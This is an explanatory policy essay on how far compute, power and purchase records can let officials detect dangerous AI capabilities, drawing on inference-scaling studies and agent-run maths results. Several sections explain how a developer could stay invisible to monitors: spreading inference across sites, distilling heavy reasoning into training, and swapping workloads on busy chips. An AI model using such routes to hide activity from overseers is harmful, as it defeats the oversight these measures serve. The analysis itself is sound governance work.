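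The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed an agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The ban would achieve little if developers could get the same capability by running smaller models for longer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written during a fellowship at MIRI, compares public test scores with each model's estimated training compute and the number of tokens it used.

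Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off as models used more tokens, and that models with more training compute did better at every inference budget. On a test of graduate-level science questions, models needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14.

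Extra inference also helped some models more than others. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger had about nine times as much training compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on one of the easier tests.

This evidence supports a modest version of the claim that training determines what a model can do. Training seems to limit how far longer reasoning can take a model, but within that limit the amount of inference compute makes a large difference. The data are limited, and the training compute figures for most closed models are estimates. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, in which many copies try the same problem and the developer keeps the best attempt. A team of agents can use that method, so the team may have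 a higher limit than a single copy.

### What a few copies have achieved

A recent mathematical proof provides unusually good evidence of how much inference an important result takes. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* dates the run to August 7–17, 2026. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years. The agents wrote 13 million lines of code for the proof-checking program Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, with only occasional high-level instructions from one researcher.

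Anthropic reports that the agents produced about six billion output tokens, using an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. That is an average of 6,300 tokens a second over 11 days. Anthropic has not published the model's size. At the earlier example's 10^12 active parameters and 10% utilisation, the agents together would have needed about 64 H100-equivalents, and their total computation would have been about one fifty-thousandth of the example's training run.

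The Fermat agents checked a proof that people already knew, as Anthropic itself acknowledges, but other agents have solved open problems with similar resources. OpenAI used nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down even when the flow starts smooth and no outside force acts on it. If each agent generated 50 tokens a second, together they would have needed about 50 of the example's chips.

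Some published costs are smaller still. The energy research group EPRINC (2026) reports that a general reasoning model resolved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, in about 32 hours for roughly $1,000. At $3 per chip-hour, $1,000 would rent about ten H100s for that long. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to solve ten long-standing problems at roughly $2,000, using the public prices of its Sol model. Willison (2026) takes this to be the cost of each problem, which would still bring the total to only about $20,000.

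Willison also points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve at the same price. A company that needed 50 attempts for each success would have spent much more than its announcement suggests. The prices are also for a different model, and the unreleased one that found the solutions may have been more expensive to run.

Bigger problems can take far more inference. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with viscosity, can also break down in three dimensions, resolving one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the solution 88 hours after the effort began. The work on this problem used about 130 billion output tokens, roughly 20 times as many as the Fermat proof.

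OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the Navier–Stokes problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at public GPT-6 Astra prices. At the same prices, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

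Even this job was small by the standards of a leading developer. On the example's assumptions, it would have needed about 4,100 H100-equivalents and 5 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had more than 400 times as much compute in December 2025.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, after working on it with Claude. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that computing power was central to the proof, but notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much he used, so the claim in its title is a guess.

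Officials are more likely to worry about hacking than about mathematics, but a computer can often check the results in both. Willison reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens when it used Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography. At $3 per chip-hour, that amount would rent about 46 H100s for a month. The mathematical results are weak evidence about tasks that depend on slow experiments or on persuading people, because those tasks give an agent less immediate feedback.

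### When better answers need more inference

One reply to the objection is that a model may need so much inference to perform at its best that using it leaves a large trace. The main analysis behind this reply is the philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), which distinguishes two ways developers might use much more compute for inference.

In Ord's first scenario, they spend it each time someone uses the model. Training compute grows slowly, and new abilities come mainly from longer reasoning. Ord offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training:

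effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If every task needs 100 times as much inference, a company with a fixed number of chips can work on only 1% as many tasks at once. A thousand copies of the imaginary model would take 100 times as long to finish their work unless the developer spread the work over 50,000 chips drawing 60 megawatts. Officials would be much more likely to notice that load, but a patient developer could keep it at 0.6 megawatts and wait.

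Ord also points out that inference is much easier to split across locations than training is. The total trace would grow, but it need not appear at any one large data center. He expected this to make it harder for governments to track leading models by watching the biggest sites.

A developer could even use heavy inference to shrink training, its most visible activity. Suppose it trained a model with a tenth of the compute in the example, using 10,000 chips instead of 100,000. By Ruiloba Portilla's figures, that model would need 14 to 25 times as many tokens to reach the same score. It might have about a third as many active parameters, so each token would take less compute. Doing the same work in the same time would then take roughly 2,200 to 4,000 chips instead of 500. The power for running the model would rise from 0.6 megawatts to between 2.7 and 4.8, but the power for training it would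 fall from 120 megawatts to 12.

Extra inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point, because a weaker model may stop improving before it matches the stronger one. Ord suggested that a 10^24 FLOP model with 10,000 times the usual inference might perform like a 10^27 FLOP model, but he acknowledged that many methods at the time stopped improving well before they could use that much compute. Ruiloba Portilla still found plateaus in 2026, though on most of his tests models could make good use of more tokens than before.

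In Ord's second scenario, developers use the extra inference during training. A model reasons at length about many problems, and the developer trains a new model to produce the same answers with less reasoning. The new model can then reason at length from a better starting point, and the process repeats.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero was trained in this way. Its neural network guided a search through thousands of possible moves, and the network then learned to predict the move the search would select. The final program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s, so the network alone played at about a professional level.

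Heavy inference would not expose a language model that had learned this way, because the developer would have done most of it before the model was finished. A few chips could then run the model. Ord warned that companies might greatly improve their leading models "without anyone outside knowing", and thought a duty to disclose current capabilities would be very valuable.

It is hard to tell how far companies have gone in this direction. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe the process directly, but he found the conditions for it were in place. Models had been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. The price of reaching a given score on a widely used benchmark was falling about 73-fold a year at the median, or 27-fold by a weighted average excluding an outlier. Prices reflect competition as well as compute, but a fall that large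 suggests that the trace of any particular ability shrinks quickly.

### Agents that do AI research

Some of the uses that would most worry a government require far more than a few copies of a model. A company that wanted its models to take over AI research would have to run many agents at once, and the agents would also need chips for their experiments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

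The agents themselves would still need only modest hardware. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its research staff, but those figures imply an average of about 1,030 agents running around the clock for every 1,000 researchers. On the example's assumptions, they would need about 520 chips. The spending figures imply a higher number. At $3 per chip-hour, $600 a day per researcher would rent about eight H100s, or about 8,300 for 1,000 researchers, although public prices include a profit margin. Both estimates are less than 1% of OpenAI's estimated compute.

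Experiments, however, already take up most of the compute that leading developers spend on research, and OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for progress that may become more important as agents remove other bottlenecks. A company whose model was brilliant at research could test few of the model's ideas without spare chips. Officials could reasonably conclude that a developer with little compute was not automating research on a large scale.

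How much compute the experiments need depends partly on who chooses them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. The model or expert under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. At least two experts tried each task, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

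Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach the same score with less than half the chip time. The figure covers seven tasks because the model refused the eighth. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

If the same held for a developer's real research, an official who judged the developer's progress from its experimental compute would underestimate it by a factor of 2.3, and the error would grow quickly. There are good reasons to doubt that the factor would be the same in real research. The tasks had fast, reliable scoring, which much real research lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant. They also examined hundreds of final submissions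 and found no experiment with a truly new component.

The test also measured time on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that a model that is twice as efficient finishes in half the time on the same hardware, but this does not mean it needs half the hardware. Leading developers run many experiments side by side, and the study did not measure how well models choose such experiments.

Greater efficiency probably won't make companies use less compute. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, as both agent use and available compute grew. A developer whose agents run fewer wasted experiments can use the same chips to run a larger number of useful ones. Its power use would look the same, but its models would improve faster.

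Agents can also replace some experiments with reasoning. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval for that gain includes zero, and its total cost rose by 53%. If the effect is real, it shifts compute from experiments to inference.

### A small job in a busy data center

Whether records can pick out a small load depends heavily on where the load is. If the developer put its 500 chips in a building of their own, the site would draw 0.6 megawatts, below the 1-megawatt threshold of the proposed federal survey and far too little for satellite analysts to notice. But the building's meter would show a new load that ran day and night, and a local utility could identify the customer. If the developer rented the chips from a cloud company, the bill would show when the job began and ended.

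The same 0.6-megawatt job would be much harder to see inside the 120-megawatt site that trained the model. The site's power draw changes by more than that for many other reasons, such as hot weather, a failed server or the end of an experiment. The power swings of 10 to 15 megawatts at Dominion's data center were about 20 times the job's power draw.

A more basic problem is that the job may not increase total compute use. A company with valuable chips tries to keep them busy, so new work usually replaces other work. In an example OpenAI gave, it had preliminary evidence on August 7, 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, and it restricted where staff could run the model. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity,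 and the total OpenAI measured hardly changed.

An official reading the electricity meter that week would have seen almost no sign that OpenAI had found something alarming or responded to it. The same substitution would hide the start of a secret project, because a company could move 500 chips from answering customers' questions to finding software flaws and the building would use about the same power.

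Methods that detect training from power readings would not help, since both kinds of work are inference. A cloud provider's bill would not help either if the developer had rented the whole cluster for years at a fixed price.

### Which companies could have the model

Someone must train a model before anyone can run it cheaply. Training the hypothetical model took 100,000 chips for 100 days, which all five developers in Epoch AI's estimates could have managed but few other companies could.

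Compute records are more useful for ruling companies out. Suppose complete purchase and rental records showed that a secretive start-up had never had more than 5,000 H100-equivalents. The start-up would have needed about five and a half years to train the imaginary model, so officials could turn to other companies.

Algorithmic progress would soon make that conclusion unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute used to reach each score on a set of tests and estimates that this amount falls about 60-fold a year. Other estimates are far lower, at roughly threefold, and MIRI's relies on weightings that the paper describes as subjective. If the 60-fold estimate were right, the start-up could match the model a year later with about 33 days of training, whereas at a threefold rate it would need almost two years.

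A company might also have a model that it did not train. At 8 bits per parameter, a copy of the imaginary model would fit on a portable drive. A thief would need only the chips to run it and would leave no training records. Ord notes that theft becomes less attractive if a model needs heavy inference to perform well, because the thief would have to pay for the inference. Anyone can download an open model, but officials can also download and test it.

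### Testing the model itself

Officials can't tell from compute records what one copy of the model can do with a given amount of inference. The most direct way to find out is to give the model tasks. For example, they could count the flaws it finds in a copy of real software.

The tests themselves need not be expensive, and the obstacle to running them is access. An average TasteVal run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, and Jaffe and Sherburn made six runs on each of the seven tasks the model accepted, for a total of about $12,000. Designing the tasks and paying the human experts cost more, but a government could reuse the tasks and the experts' work with every new model.

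Testers would have to vary the inference budget, because a single score at a low budget could badly understate what the company could achieve with 10,000 agents. According to Ord, OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. Compute records would help testers choose realistic budgets. A company with the 100,000-chip cluster from the example could run about 200,000 copies at once, so a test with ten copies might reveal little about what the company could do with a serious effort.

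Refusals also complicate testing. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the task that Opus 5.5 refused as missing data. Officials testing for dangerous abilities would meet many more refusals, and would need a version of the model without the safeguards that cause them to find out whether it could do the tasks.

If a company denies access, people who have seen the model may be the next best source. OpenAI began its work on the Millennium Prize Problems after hearing rumours on September 1 that someone had solved two of them. It later learned that the rumour came from work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, but not Navier–Stokes. The rumour was wrong about the result but right that outsiders had made a major advance using AI, which OpenAI would not have learned from purchase records or power readings.

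Officials would also have to repeat their tests, because early results can understate the finished model's abilities, as they did for Mythos Preview. The model that solved Navier–Stokes was still in training, and OpenAI switched its agents to a newer version during the four-day effort.
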